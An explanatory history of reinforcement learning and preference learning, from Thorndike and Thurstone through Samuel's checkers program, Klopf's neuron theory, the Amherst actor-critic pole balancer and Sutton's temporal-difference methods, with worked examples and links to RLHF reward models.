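# Reinforcement learning in the 1970s and 1980s and its link to learning from human preferences

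## Reward and preference before 1970

To turn a language model into an assistant, developers ask people to pick the better answer in each pair of its answers. They train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons to give a higher score to the answer a person would probably prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines two fields that developed separately. Reinforcement learning trains a system to act by letting it try actions and adjusting it according to a numerical reward, without showing it the correct action. Preference learning infers a ranking or a scoring function from choices between alternatives. Both go back to experimental psychology in the early twentieth century. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and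 Human Feedback*, also trace RLHF to control theory and economics, and argue that it retains assumptions from each of these fields, often unnoticed.

### Reward

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the animal worked a simple device, and watched how they learned to get out. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) drew the law of effect from such experiments. Under this law, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those that bring satisfaction at once or almost at once become more firmly connected with the situation, and the animal is more likely to repeat them when the situation recurs. Responses that bring discomfort become less likely. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the bigger the change. Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour, as a state that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to keep.

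A delayed reward has a weaker effect. Thorndike imagined four boxes that open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button. He expected the cat to learn fastest in the one-second box and almost certainly never in the slowest. By the time the slowest box opens, the cat has done many other things, and nothing about the food shows which action opened the door. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave this difficulty its modern name, credit assignment, in 1961. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. It is harder in a board game, where credit for a single final result must be divided among thirty or forty moves.

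Thorndike also speculated that each nerve cell keeps the connections that favour its own life processes and weakens the rest, which would make the animal's learning "an instinct of its neurones". Sixty years later, an Air Force scientist built a theory on a similar idea.

Nobody shows Thorndike's cat what to do, and Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses this to distinguish reinforcement learning from most other machine learning. Under instruction, the learner gets the right answer and computes an error. If its output was 7 and should have been 5, the error is +2, which gives both the direction and the size of the correction. Under evaluation, the learner gets only a grade. A reward of 0.6 doesn't show which action was best, or even whether 0.6 is a good result in that situation, so the learner has to explore by trying other actions. Barto compares the source of reward to a film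 critic, who can pan a film without any idea of how to make a better one. The critic could even judge the film by its effect on an audience, without watching it. Evaluation can therefore train a system when no one knows the right answer.

Researchers blurred this distinction for a long time. Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" for a machine in 1948, and in 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated reward learning in a small neural network on a digital computer. A year later they had moved on to classifying patterns, which needs no reward. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff described their method as trial and error, although it worked by correcting errors against known answers. Barto thinks this confusion is one reason reinforcement learning stayed marginal, because people believed they were already studying it. In a later article, *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, he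 suggests that "trial-and-evaluation" would have been the better phrase.

The mathematics of delayed reward came from elsewhere. As Lambert and colleagues point out, Richard Bellman (1957) and Ronald Howard (1960) worked on optimal control, before reinforcement learning existed as a field. Their framework, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action, and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward k steps away counts for γ^k times its face value. The value V(s) of a state is the largest total of discounted reward that one can expect to collect from that state onwards. The Bellman equation ties the value of each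 state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward, and the sum is the average value of the next state s′, weighted by probability.

For example, a machine can be either good or worn. A good machine earns 10 in a week and is worn by the end of it. The owner of a worn machine can run it for another week and earn 4, or repair it, earning nothing that week but starting the next with a good machine. If γ is 0.9 and the owner always repairs, then V(good) = 10 + 0.9 V(worn) and V(worn) = 0 + 0.9 V(good). Substitution gives V(good) = 10 + 0.81 V(good), so V(good) = 10/0.19 = 52.6 and V(worn) = 47.4. Running the worn machine for one more week before repairing it would be worth 4 + 0.9 × 47.4 = 46.6, slightly less than 47.4, so repair is the right choice and the two values satisfy the equation.

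Repairing the machine is better because V(good) includes the 10 that arrives a week later, whereas an owner who looked only at this week's takings would choose the 4. This is how a value function handles credit assignment. The best choice also depends on how much the owner values later rewards. With γ at 0.5, running the worn machine forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8, while repairing it is worth 7.

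This calculation requires the full table of rewards and probabilities in advance. A cat in a box has no such table, and much of reinforcement learning after 1970 consists of ways to approximate the solution from experience alone. With or without the table, someone has to set the rewards from outside, for example by deciding that a week's running is worth 10.

### Preference

The quality of a piece of handwriting or an essay has no obvious numerical score, but people can still say which of two specimens is better. Such a judgment is evaluation in Barto's sense, since the judge need not be able to produce either specimen, let alone the ideal one. Psychologists worked on how to turn many such judgments into numbers.

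Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published an answer in 1927. If one observer compares the same two specimens on many occasions, the verdict varies. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used this inconsistency as his raw material. Each specimen produces in the observer an impression of excellence, which fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a most common value, and on any given occasion the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the higher impression at that moment. Thurstone spaced out his scale so that the fluctuations form a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Specimens that lie far apart on the scale hardly ever change places. For specimens close together the two distributions overlap and the worse one often wins, so the proportion of wins measures the distance between them:

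S1 − S2 = x12 √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

S1 and S2 are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, and σ1 and σ2 are the spreads of the impressions they make. The correlation r accounts for influences such as a generous mood, which lifts both impressions at once. The term x12 is the observed proportion of wins, converted into standard deviations of the normal curve. If every pair had its own r, there would always be more unknowns than equations, so Thurstone set out five progressively simpler cases. In Case V, the simplest, all spreads are equal and r is zero, so the distance between the specimens is 1.414 times x12, measured in units of the common spread. A specimen that wins 76% of its comparisons with another has an x12 of 0.71 and lies 1.0 unit above it.

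Thurstone remarked that Case V was the equation behind Thorndike's scale of handwriting quality, and that Thorndike had not shown the theory underneath it. Thorndike also formulated the law of effect, so he contributed to the study of both reward and preference, though apparently without connecting them.

The method did not depend on weight, length or any other physical measurement. Thurstone later considered this its main characteristic, and in *The Measurement of Value* he called its unit "frankly subjective". He also applied the method to opinions on disputed public issues. Because he was now pooling single judgments from many people instead of repeated judgments from one, he had to assume further that the impressions across the whole group formed one normal distribution. He thought this safe enough unless prejudice for or against some feature of the specimens split the group. Developers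 make much the same assumption when they combine the comparisons of many paid raters into one reward model, and it seems less safe for moral or political questions than for penmanship.

Reward models usually rest on a close relative of Thurstone's equation, the Bradley-Terry model. Every item has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Taking the logarithm of each strength as the item's score s gives

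P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Suppose that answer A has a score of 1.2 and answer B has a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so people should prefer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or in about 73 out of 100 comparisons. Thurstone's model uses a normal curve instead of this logistic one, but the curves are so similar that the two models usually fit data about equally well.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 without knowing that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published it in 1928 for ranking chess players. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways of arriving at it, from psychological axioms to the rules of a playground game. So the appearance of the same formula in two fields is weak evidence that one field took it from the other.

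Comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores, because only the difference enters the formula. If both scores rise by 100, to 101.2 and 100.2, the probability is still 0.73, so no amount of data could distinguish the two sets of scores. Similarly, multiplying all the strengths by the same number changes nothing. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, as Thurstone had said of his own scale, and an item's score shows only how it compares with the others, not whether it is good or bad. Two excellent answers can produce the same comparisons as two dreadful ones. The size of a difference does have meaning, since doubling the gap from 1 to 2 raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

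Those sizes can be recovered only because judges are inconsistent. If A beat B every time, the data would show that A ranks above B but not by how much, and the best-fitting score for A would grow without limit. To keep all estimates finite, Hamilton and colleagues require that, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other at least once.

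Using the model also means assuming that the odds in people's preferences multiply. If judges prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. No assignment of scores could represent judges who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from an assumption about choices among larger sets of options. His choice axiom requires that the relative odds of two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If people choosing among A, B and C take A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, then removing C must raise A's share to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and B's to 37.5%, which keeps the ratio of five to three. The axiom implies that every option has a strength and that people choose it in proportion to that strength. With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*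 (2017) notes that Luce's model also fits into Thurstone's framework if the fluctuations follow a double-exponential distribution instead of a normal one. Luce did not expect the axiom to hold everywhere. People facing a complicated choice tend to sort the options into categories first, and he thought the outcome would then probably depend on the categories.

### Samuel's checkers program

While these theories developed in separate journals, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a checkers (draughts) program that used an idea from each side in successive versions. He worked on checkers in his spare time through the 1950s. His paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how the program looks several moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as piece advantage, mobility and control of the centre. The program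 then works backwards from these scores, assuming that it will pick the highest at its own turns and the opponent the lowest, to get a "backed-up" score for the current position.

The program had to learn the weights. Samuel had no list of correct scores for it to copy, and he wanted it to learn from more than one result per game. But looking ahead improves a score, because the deeper the search, the less a crude weighted sum matters. So the program used its later, better-informed score to correct its earlier one.

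At each turn, Samuel's program computed and saved the plain score of the current position. At its next turn, it computed the backed-up score of the new position and subtracted the saved score. Samuel called the difference delta. If the saved score was 4 and the backed-up score one turn later was 9, delta was +5 and the earlier score was probably too low. Features that had raised that score then deserved more weight, and features that had lowered it deserved less. A negative delta called for the opposite. For each feature, the program kept a running correlation between the sign of the feature's contribution and the sign of delta. It used these correlations to set the weights instead of changing the weights directly.

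A checkers program that trains its scores on its own later scores can learn scores that are perfectly consistent with one another but unrelated to the game. For example, it might settle on features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Samuel guarded against this by setting the piece-advantage term himself and not letting the program change it. He described the term as in effect one of the instructions that define the task. He noted that if its sign were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces. The fixed term served roughly the same purpose as reward in later systems.

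For practice, a learning version of the program, Alpha, played against a fixed version, Beta, which took over Alpha's weights when Alpha won. In an early series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its weights were unstable, partly because the program assigned credit poorly. It ignored small deltas, so it credited the positions that allowed a spectacular move but not the quieter ones that had led to it. Samuel then let the interval between the two scores lengthen until delta was large enough to count. After this and several other changes, Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6, though Samuel warned that the two results were not strictly comparable. He judged the program a better-than-average player. Barto regards the method as a forerunner of the temporal-difference algorithms of the 1980s.

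The program of 1959 already followed published games of checkers masters. Samuel used them to measure how well it agreed with the move in the book and, for a version that learned by memorising positions, to choose among several sets of weights. But the program gave no weight to the fact that the book move was presumably the best one. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), turned the masters' choices themselves into training material, about 250,000 positions in all. The program went through each game and, at every position, set the master's move beside all the legal moves that the master had passed over. For each feature it counted the rejected moves in which the feature was higher than in the book move (H) and those in which it was lower (L). The weight of the feature was then

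C = (L − H) / (L + H)

Suppose a master chooses one of nine possible moves. If mobility is lower in six of the rejected moves than in the chosen one, and higher in the other two, then L is 6, H is 2 and C is 0.5, which suggests that masters prefer greater mobility. A feature that is always highest in the chosen move gets +1, one that is always lowest gets −1, and one with no bearing on the choice ends up near zero. In practice, Samuel added up the counts over all the positions before computing C. He had tried more elaborate schemes and was surprised that this one worked best. It processed 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with roughly one a minute in actual play. The method treated the book move as the only good one, which Samuel knew was false in some positions, but he expected such errors to average out over many games.

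The procedure is preference learning, as researchers in the early 1990s recognised, because each count records a comparison in which an expert preferred one position to another, and the result is a scoring function. But it is much cruder than the Bradley-Terry model. It contains no probabilities, ignores how much higher or lower a feature is, and weighs every feature separately, so two features that measure nearly the same thing count twice. Samuel seems to have come up with the idea himself, since his footnotes refer to chess programs and integer programming but not to the psychologists' work on comparison.

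Samuel measured success by applying the same formula to whole scores. He counted how many alternatives the program rated below the master's move and how many it rated as high or higher. Perfect agreement would give 1. The weighted sum stopped improving at 0.26, after about 50,000 moves. A newer scheme, the signature table, looked up a value for each combination of features instead of adding up separate weights, and it reached 0.48. Using these tables without any look-ahead, the program ranked the master's move first, with no ties, 38% of the time. The program still could not beat the best humans. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played by mail against the weighted-sum version and drew one hurried game over the board.

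Samuel later thought less of the signature tables. In the draft of an epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he admitted that his hopes for them "were never realized", since even players who were not masters had learned to steer the program into positions that it handled badly. He now saw a "grievous omission" in the training material, which showed the program which moves the experts chose but not their reasons. The program could only credit or blame all its features more or less indiscriminately, and the method relied on the errors averaging out. He wrote that its improving at all was "more a triumph of brute speed" than proof of any merit in the procedure.

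## From Klopf's reward-seeking neuron to the pole-balancing controller, 1972 to 1983

Thorndike had speculated that each nerve cell serves its own interests, and A. Harry Klopf, a postdoctoral researcher at the Air Force Cambridge Research Laboratories in Massachusetts, built a theory on much the same idea. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, Klopf (1972) took the psychologist B. F. Skinner's scheme of reward learning in whole animals and applied it to the single neuron.

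### The neuron as hedonist

Klopf started by comparing brains to societies. Both are networks of one basic kind of element, neurons or people. Both spread their memory over many elements and can recover lost functions after heavy damage, such as a head wound or a bombing campaign. In a society, individuals adapt by making new contacts according to local circumstances. Klopf supposed that neurons also adapt individually, so a brain can learn without a central learning mechanism.

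Klopf wrote this down as a chain of equivalences, calling two systems equivalent if they adapt and process information in essentially similar ways. He conjectured that nervous systems are equivalent to social systems because a neuron is equivalent to a man. He reasoned that man is a hedonist, since Aristotle held that all human action aims at happiness, and that the neuron must therefore be one too. He defined a neuron's pleasure as depolarisation, a change in the cell's voltage that brings it closer to firing, and its pain as hyperpolarisation, the opposite change.

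This argument is very weak, and Klopf admitted that his reasoning was less than rigorous. He said he would not have taken the idea so far without support from experiments. He thought it could explain, for example, why epilepsy gets worse over time. A diseased patch of brain keeps sending excitation into the healthy tissue around it, and if excitation acts as a reward, it will strengthen the excitatory connections that were recently active there.

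Klopf also proposed that living things aim at heterostasis, a condition in which some variable is at its maximum. For a neuron, this variable is the excitation it receives minus the inhibition. The common view was that living things aim at homeostasis, a steady state in which temperature, blood sugar and other essential variables stay within safe limits. In Klopf's theory, homeostasis is a subgoal, because an animal has to stay in working order to keep obtaining excitation. A homeostatic system can reach its target and stop, whereas Klopf thought that living systems rarely or never reach heterostasis. He defined "seeking" a goal simply as converging on a state through feedback.

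In the mathematical version, impulses arrive at synapse i (the junction where one neuron acts on another) with frequency f_i, and the synapse has a weight w_i, positive if it is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. The neuron fires when the sum of all the products w_i f_i reaches a threshold. Learning follows three rules:

1. When the neuron fires, every synapse that was active in the run-up becomes eligible for change.
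2. If further depolarisation follows within a limited time, the eligible excitatory synapses grow stronger, and the neuron is more likely to fire the next time it receives a similar input.
3. If hyperpolarisation follows, the eligible inhibitory synapses grow stronger, and the neuron is less likely to fire.

None of these rules weakens a synapse, so the neuron loses a response only by building up inhibition against it. Klopf took the timing from experiments on Pavlovian conditioning, in which a reward works best about 400 milliseconds after the signal and has no effect if it comes at the same moment or more than a few seconds later. Stronger excitation or inhibition produces a bigger change.

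Klopf had to rule out two ways such a neuron could reward itself. First, it could get more net excitation by setting its inhibitory weights to zero and its excitatory weights to their upper limits, whatever happened to the animal. Klopf excluded this because only a neuron that gets more excitation by firing at the right times can contribute to learning and survival. Second, if an input could strengthen the synapse it arrived through, any recurring input would reinforce itself, and the animal would form habits regardless of their consequences. Klopf therefore assumed that a reinforcing signal cannot change the synapses that carry it, a condition he called zerosetting.

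Eligibility is a partial answer to the credit assignment problem. Because each synapse keeps a temporary mark of its recent activity, a reward can change it after the activity has ended. But all the recently active synapses share the credit, and activity more than a few seconds before the reward gets none. Klopf saw how longer sequences might form. In his theory, any input that arrives just after a neuron fires rewards that firing and can also be the stimulus for the next.

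Klopf applied the theory widely. He considered families, cities and nations to be heterostats, and he held that the experience of pleasure was identical with the depolarisation of certain neurons. He also suggested that engineers could build the element in hardware and use it as the basic component of intelligent machines. The Air Force decided to pay for a test of this proposal.

### The project at Amherst

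The contract ran from September 1977 to August 1980, with money from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Avionics Laboratory at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Three professors at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Nico Spinelli, William Kilmer and Michael Arbib, directed the project. Andrew Barto, who had just finished a doctorate in computer science, joined as a postdoctoral researcher. Richard Sutton, a new graduate student with a degree in psychology, joined soon afterwards, and Charles Anderson a little later. In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, Barto recalls that the Air Force asked only for reports and that the professors gave the newcomers almost complete freedom, with no pressure to publish. Two more Air Force contracts followed, and Anderson (1986) acknowledged all three in his dissertation.

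Klopf was by then working at Wright-Patterson and was the Air Force's project engineer, so he helped oversee the assessment of his own theory. The Amherst group was nevertheless critical of it, and Barto writes that not all of the theory survived their examination.

Barto and Sutton worked through about a dozen variants of Klopf's element and reported the results in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (1981), which runs to more than 500 pages. One difficulty was that the same input both made the neuron fire and rewarded or punished it for having fired before. Klopf had noticed that these two effects could interfere and counted this in the theory's favour, since people who have just suffered a great disappointment often react badly to whatever comes next. Barto and Sutton listed the conflict among the problems of their early models and went on to elements with a separate input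 for reinforcement. This was a large departure from Klopf, for whom every input was a potential reward, and it brought the element closer to the modern arrangement, in which a learner receives observations and, separately, a single number as its reward.

Sutton and Barto kept two of Klopf's ideas. One was that a learner should maximise an evaluation, whereas most learning machines of the time worked to reduce an error to zero. The other was eligibility, which they turned into a trace that rises when a connection is active and then decays exponentially. They later dedicated the second edition of their textbook on reinforcement learning to Klopf's memory.

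Barto and Sutton also joined their elements into small networks. Existing associative memories could learn to give a certain output for each input pattern, but only if a teacher supplied the output. Barto and Sutton's networks tried different outputs and kept those that brought more reward. In one simulation, a network learned to find its way by landmarks and relearned after its surroundings changed. They concluded only that such networks were possible in principle and that large ones still had to be assembled. In his foreword, Spinelli went further, calling it highly probable that only goal-seeking components would lead to an understanding of abilities such as vision. This turned out to be wrong, at least for engineering, since machines later learned to recognise images mainly by correcting errors on labelled examples.

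Other researchers also worked on learning from reward in the 1970s. Bernard Widrow, whose error-correcting method of 1960 had helped to confuse the two kinds of learning, revised that method in 1973 with Gupta and Maitra so that it needed only a signal of success or failure. They called this "learning with a critic", in contrast to learning with a teacher. Their system learned blackjack by treating all its decisions in a game as right if it won and wrong if it lost. Learning automata were simpler. An automaton has a probability for each action and raises the probability of an action that earns a reward, for example by a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so that 0.5 becomes 0.55. Most automata received no information about their situation, so they could find the best single action but could not learn to vary it with circumstances. Ian Witten's adaptive controller of 1977 came closest to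 the later Amherst design. It used the reward and its estimate of the next state's value to correct its estimate of the current state's value, and it adjusted its choice of actions separately. Witten started from the control of Markov decision processes, not from Klopf's neurons. Sutton later listed his work, with Samuel's checkers program, among the early uses of such methods.

### Balancing a pole

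The best-known result of the project is a controller that learned to balance a pole in a computer simulation. The pole is hinged to a cart that runs along a short, straight track. The controller can only push the cart left or right, always with the same force, and must keep the pole from falling and the cart from hitting either end of the track. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, argued that an element inside a learning network faces a problem at least as hard as this one. The experiment therefore still tested Klopf's proposal, since each element in a network of goal-seeking elements must be able to learn from scarce and late information about the effects of its own output.

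Control engineers can solve the problem easily if they know the equations of motion, but the Amherst controller did not have them. *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations* (Anderson, 1987) describes a version in which each push has a force of 10 newtons and the controller receives a signal r. This signal is −1 if the pole leans more than 12 degrees from the vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre of the track, and 0 otherwise. Anderson found that random pushes keep the pole up for about 12 steps on average. A controller that learns to last for thousands of steps still gets only one piece of outside feedback, at the end, and has to work out which of its pushes were mistakes.

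Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers had given the same problem to a program called BOXES in 1968. Four numbers describe the system at any moment: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. BOXES divides the range of each number into a few intervals, and each combination of intervals is a box with its own stored instruction, left or right. The Amherst group used three intervals for the cart's position, three for its speed, six for the pole's angle and three for its angular speed, which makes 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 162 boxes. The only information the controller receives about the system's state is which box it is in.

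Politis and Licata (1983) explain how BOXES learns in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*. They worked at a research institute in Michigan and were investigating for the Air Force whether the Amherst controller could help sharpen radar images. Whenever the system enters a box, it follows the box's instruction, and a clock measures the time until the pole falls or the cart reaches the end of the track. On a later trial, the system tries the opposite instruction, and it keeps whichever one led to the longer survival. Because the program learns only from failures, its learning slows as it improves and fails less often.

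The Amherst controller could learn between failures because it had two parts. The associative search element (ASE) chose the pushes. The adaptive critic element (ACE) predicted failure, so it could evaluate a push immediately. Researchers now call the ASE the actor, the ACE the critic, and the whole design actor-critic.

The ASE has a weight w_i for each region i. When the system is in region i, the ASE adds a small random number to w_i and pushes right (y = +1) if the total is zero or more, and left (y = −1) if it is negative. All the weights start at zero, so at first the random number alone determines the direction. As a weight moves further from zero, the random number matters less, and the ASE almost always pushes the same way in that region.

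Each region also has an eligibility e_i, which records how recently the controller was there and which way it pushed. With x_i equal to 1 for the current region and 0 for all others, the eligibility changes at every step according to

e_i ← δ e_i + (1 − δ) y x_i

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the trace fades. This is Klopf's eligibility with one improvement. His neuron could learn only from having fired, whereas a push to the left leaves a negative trace here and a push to the right a positive one, so the controller learns from both.

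The critic has its own weight v_i for each region, which is its prediction for that region. The prediction p(t) at time t is simply the v of the current region. It estimates the discounted total of future failure signals. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a region from which the pole always falls ten steps later should have a value of about −0.63, and one from which it falls fifty steps later about −0.08. The critic combines its predictions with the outside signal r to form an internal signal:

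r̂(t) = r(t) + γ p(t) − p(t − 1)

Both elements learn from this number:

w_i ← w_i + α r̂ e_i

v_i ← v_i + β r̂ x̄_i

The constants α and β set the speed of learning. The trace x̄_i is like e_i but leaves out the direction of the push, since the critic needs only a record of where the system has been. This trace fades at its own rate, λ.

To see one update in numbers, take α = 10, β = 0.5, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, chosen here for easy arithmetic. The system is in region A, where the critic's prediction is −0.40, and the controller pushes right. At the next step the system is in region B, with a prediction of −0.10. The pole is still up, so r is 0 and

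r̂ = 0 + 0.95 × (−0.10) − (−0.40) = 0.305

The push has made failure look more remote. If this was the first visit to A, its eligibility trace is 0.1, and its weight rises by 10 × 0.305 × 0.1 = 0.305, which makes a push to the right more likely next time. One step before A, the controller had pushed left in region C. C's eligibility trace started at −0.1 and has faded to −0.09, so its weight falls by about 0.27, which makes a push to the left in C more likely. This change is slightly smaller than the one for A, so the earlier push gets less credit. The critic's trace for A is 0.2, and its prediction for A rises by 0.5 × 0.305 × 0.2 = 0.03, from −0.40 to −0.37.

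Suppose instead that the pole falls immediately after the push in A. No region follows, so the new prediction counts as zero and r̂ is −1 + 0.40 = −0.60. The controller becomes less likely to push right in A, and the critic's prediction for A becomes more negative. If the critic had already predicted −1, r̂ would have been zero. A fully predicted failure changes nothing when it happens, because the critic has already penalized the earlier pushes that led into that region.

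The system can also stay in one region for several steps, which leaves the prediction unchanged. In region A, the formula then gives r̂ = 0.95 × (−0.40) + 0.40 = 0.02, so each step survived in a dangerous region slightly reinforces the recent pushes.

Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, credits Sutton with the critic's rule. It closely resembles Samuel's delta, the difference between an earlier score and a better-informed later one, but adds an outside reward and a discount. Sutton developed his general theory of such temporal differences later. Barto traces the line of work back to Klopf's idea that any event can reinforce what came before it, and names Samuel as an earlier precursor. In the 1983 controller, entering a safer region reinforces the previous push, even though the controller has not yet succeeded or failed. Klopf had no formula for how much reinforcement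 such an event should give, so the critic's rule adds one by setting the amount equal to the change in the critic's prediction.

Because r̂ already includes a prediction of future reinforcement, the actor can learn as if only the next moment mattered. Barto describes this as following a tactical objective that serves a strategic one. The method depends on the critic's accuracy, but the critic starts out as untrained as the actor. Anderson notes that early in training the critic often assigns credit and blame to the wrong pushes.

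### How well it worked

Politis and Licata report that in Barto's simulation of BOXES, the program lasted about 4,000 steps on average after some 100 trials, where a trial is one attempt that ends in failure. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto (1985) give the clearest figures for the actor-critic controller in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*. They counted the failures before the first trial that lasted 10,000 steps, or about 3.3 minutes of simulated time at fifty steps a second, and a typical run had about 70. The two measures differ, since one is an average and the other is the first success at a fixed level. Even so, the controller reached more than twice the balancing time in fewer trials, so the critic probably made a substantial difference.

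Politis and Licata reprogrammed the controller and found an error in the Amherst program. Once they corrected it, the pole hit its limits within a single time step and the controller could not learn. They therefore used a pole 10 metres long instead of 0.25 metres, which made the task easier because a long pole falls slowly. In a typical run, the controller passed 10,000 steps on its 28th trial, and runs with different random numbers gave similar results. Selfridge and colleagues later used a 1-metre pole and also found that length mattered. Their controller failed an average of 119 times before mastering a pole two-thirds as long and as heavy, against 67 times for the standard pole.

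Starting with an easier problem helped. A controller that learned to balance the standard pole before switching to the short one needed only 73 failures in all. On a 2-metre track, it needed more than 250 failures when it started from nothing, but only 82 in total when Selfridge and colleagues shortened the track in stages from 4.8 metres. They attributed part of the benefit to the crudeness of the failure signal. It doesn't show gradual improvement, so on a hard task the learner has little guidance until it has found a fairly good solution. The critic provides some of the missing guidance, and a well-chosen sequence of tasks provides more.

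The 162 regions, which people had designed, also account for much of the controller's success. Anderson removed them and gave a similar controller the four measurements directly. With a single layer of weights, it still lasted only about 16 steps at the end of training, hardly better than random pushing. When he added a second layer, which let the network form its own combinations of the measurements, it reached an average of 120,000 steps per trial, but only after about 8,000 failures. Some of the difficulty arose because Anderson had deliberately shifted the inputs to make them less suited to the task. Still, most of the gap between 70 failures and 8,000 probably reflects knowledge that Michie, Chambers and the Amherst group had put into the regions.

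### Where the reward came from

The researchers wrote a rule with two limits, one for the angle of the pole and one for the position of the cart, and the computer applied it at every step, so no human judged the controller's behaviour. The critic only predicted what this rule would produce. Barto calls the source of the basic reward a "fixed critic" and the part that learns to anticipate it an "adaptive critic". He suggests that evolution has wired the fixed critic into animals, whereas the programmers wrote the one for the pole. Some later systems for training language models also use an adaptive critic, but their basic reward often comes from human judgments.

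The failure signal did not favour an upright pole over one that leaned by 11 degrees. Anderson pointed out that a designer who wanted a vertical pole could set r to 1 whenever the angle was near zero. Selfridge and colleagues did the reverse, penalising every step with the pole within one degree of vertical by one tenth of the penalty for failure. The controller cut the share of time the pole spent in that range from 22% to 8%, even though keeping a pole near vertical is the natural way to balance it. A larger penalty cut that share further, but it also made the penalty for failure smaller by comparison, and the controller failed more often.

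They suggested that a robot should have a structure of purposes instead of one. It would first avoid failure, then keep the pole upright, then keep it still, and finally do all this with as little work as possible. To train the same controller on these purposes, someone would have had to express each one as a number and decide how much weight to give it.

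## Temporal-difference learning and Q-learning, 1984 to 1989

The critic in the pole-balancing controller worked, but no one could explain why or prove that it would. Sutton explored its learning rule in his 1984 doctoral dissertation. Later, at GTE Laboratories in Massachusetts, he studied the rule apart from the controller, purely as a way of making predictions. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) attributed most of his progress to this simplification.

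### Learning from the next forecast

Suppose a weather forecaster estimates every day how likely it is to rain on Saturday. The usual way to learn from these forecasts is to wait until Saturday and compare each one with the weather. Sutton proposed comparing each forecast with the next day's instead. If the forecaster says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, Monday's forecast was probably too low. The forecaster can raise the estimate for days like Monday before knowing whether it rains on Saturday.

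It seems odd to correct one guess by another when the facts are only a few days off. But Sutton showed that one version of the method produces exactly the same learning as waiting. Suppose the forecasts from Monday to Friday are 0.50, 0.75, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, and it then rains, which counts as 1. Monday's forecast was 0.50 too low. The daily changes, +0.25, −0.15, +0.20, +0.10 and +0.10, also add up to 0.50. In general, if P_1 to P_m are the predictions, z is the outcome and P_{m+1} stands for z, then

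z − P_t = (P_{t+1} − P_t) + (P_{t+2} − P_{t+1}) + … + (P_{m+1} − P_m)

because all the terms in between cancel.

The predictions depend on a set of weights w, for example on how much importance the forecaster attaches to cloud or falling pressure. The standard error-correcting method changes the weights for each prediction by

Δw_t = α (z − P_t) ∇P_t

Here α is the learning rate, and the gradient ∇P_t shows how strongly each weight affects the prediction. If the prediction is a weighted sum of the observations, the gradient is simply the list of observations, and this is the rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. Sutton replaced the error z − P_t with the sum of changes and then regrouped the terms by the day on which each change happens:

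Δw_t = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) (∇P_1 + ∇P_2 + … + ∇P_t)

He called this procedure TD(1). Each change in the forecast corrects all the earlier forecasts equally. If the forecaster adds up the corrections and applies them at the end of the week, the total is the same as under the Widrow-Hoff rule. But TD(1) needs only the two latest predictions and a running sum of gradients, whereas the Widrow-Hoff rule has to store the whole week's data and do all its computing on Saturday. For sequences of up to M steps, TD(1) can run with about 1/M as much memory and computing speed.

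Sutton then let the corrections fade with time:

Δw_t = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) (∇P_t + λ∇P_{t−1} + λ²∇P_{t−2} + …)

This is TD(λ), with λ between 0 and 1, which Gerald Tesauro later used in his backgammon program TD-Gammon. If λ is 0.3, the drop of 0.15 on Wednesday corrects Tuesday's forecast in full and Monday's by 30% as much. The learner can update the sum in the second bracket at each step by multiplying the old sum by λ and adding the newest gradient, so the sum works like the fading trace in the pole-balancing critic. TD(0) corrects only the latest prediction, and its formula is the standard one with the next prediction in place of the outcome.

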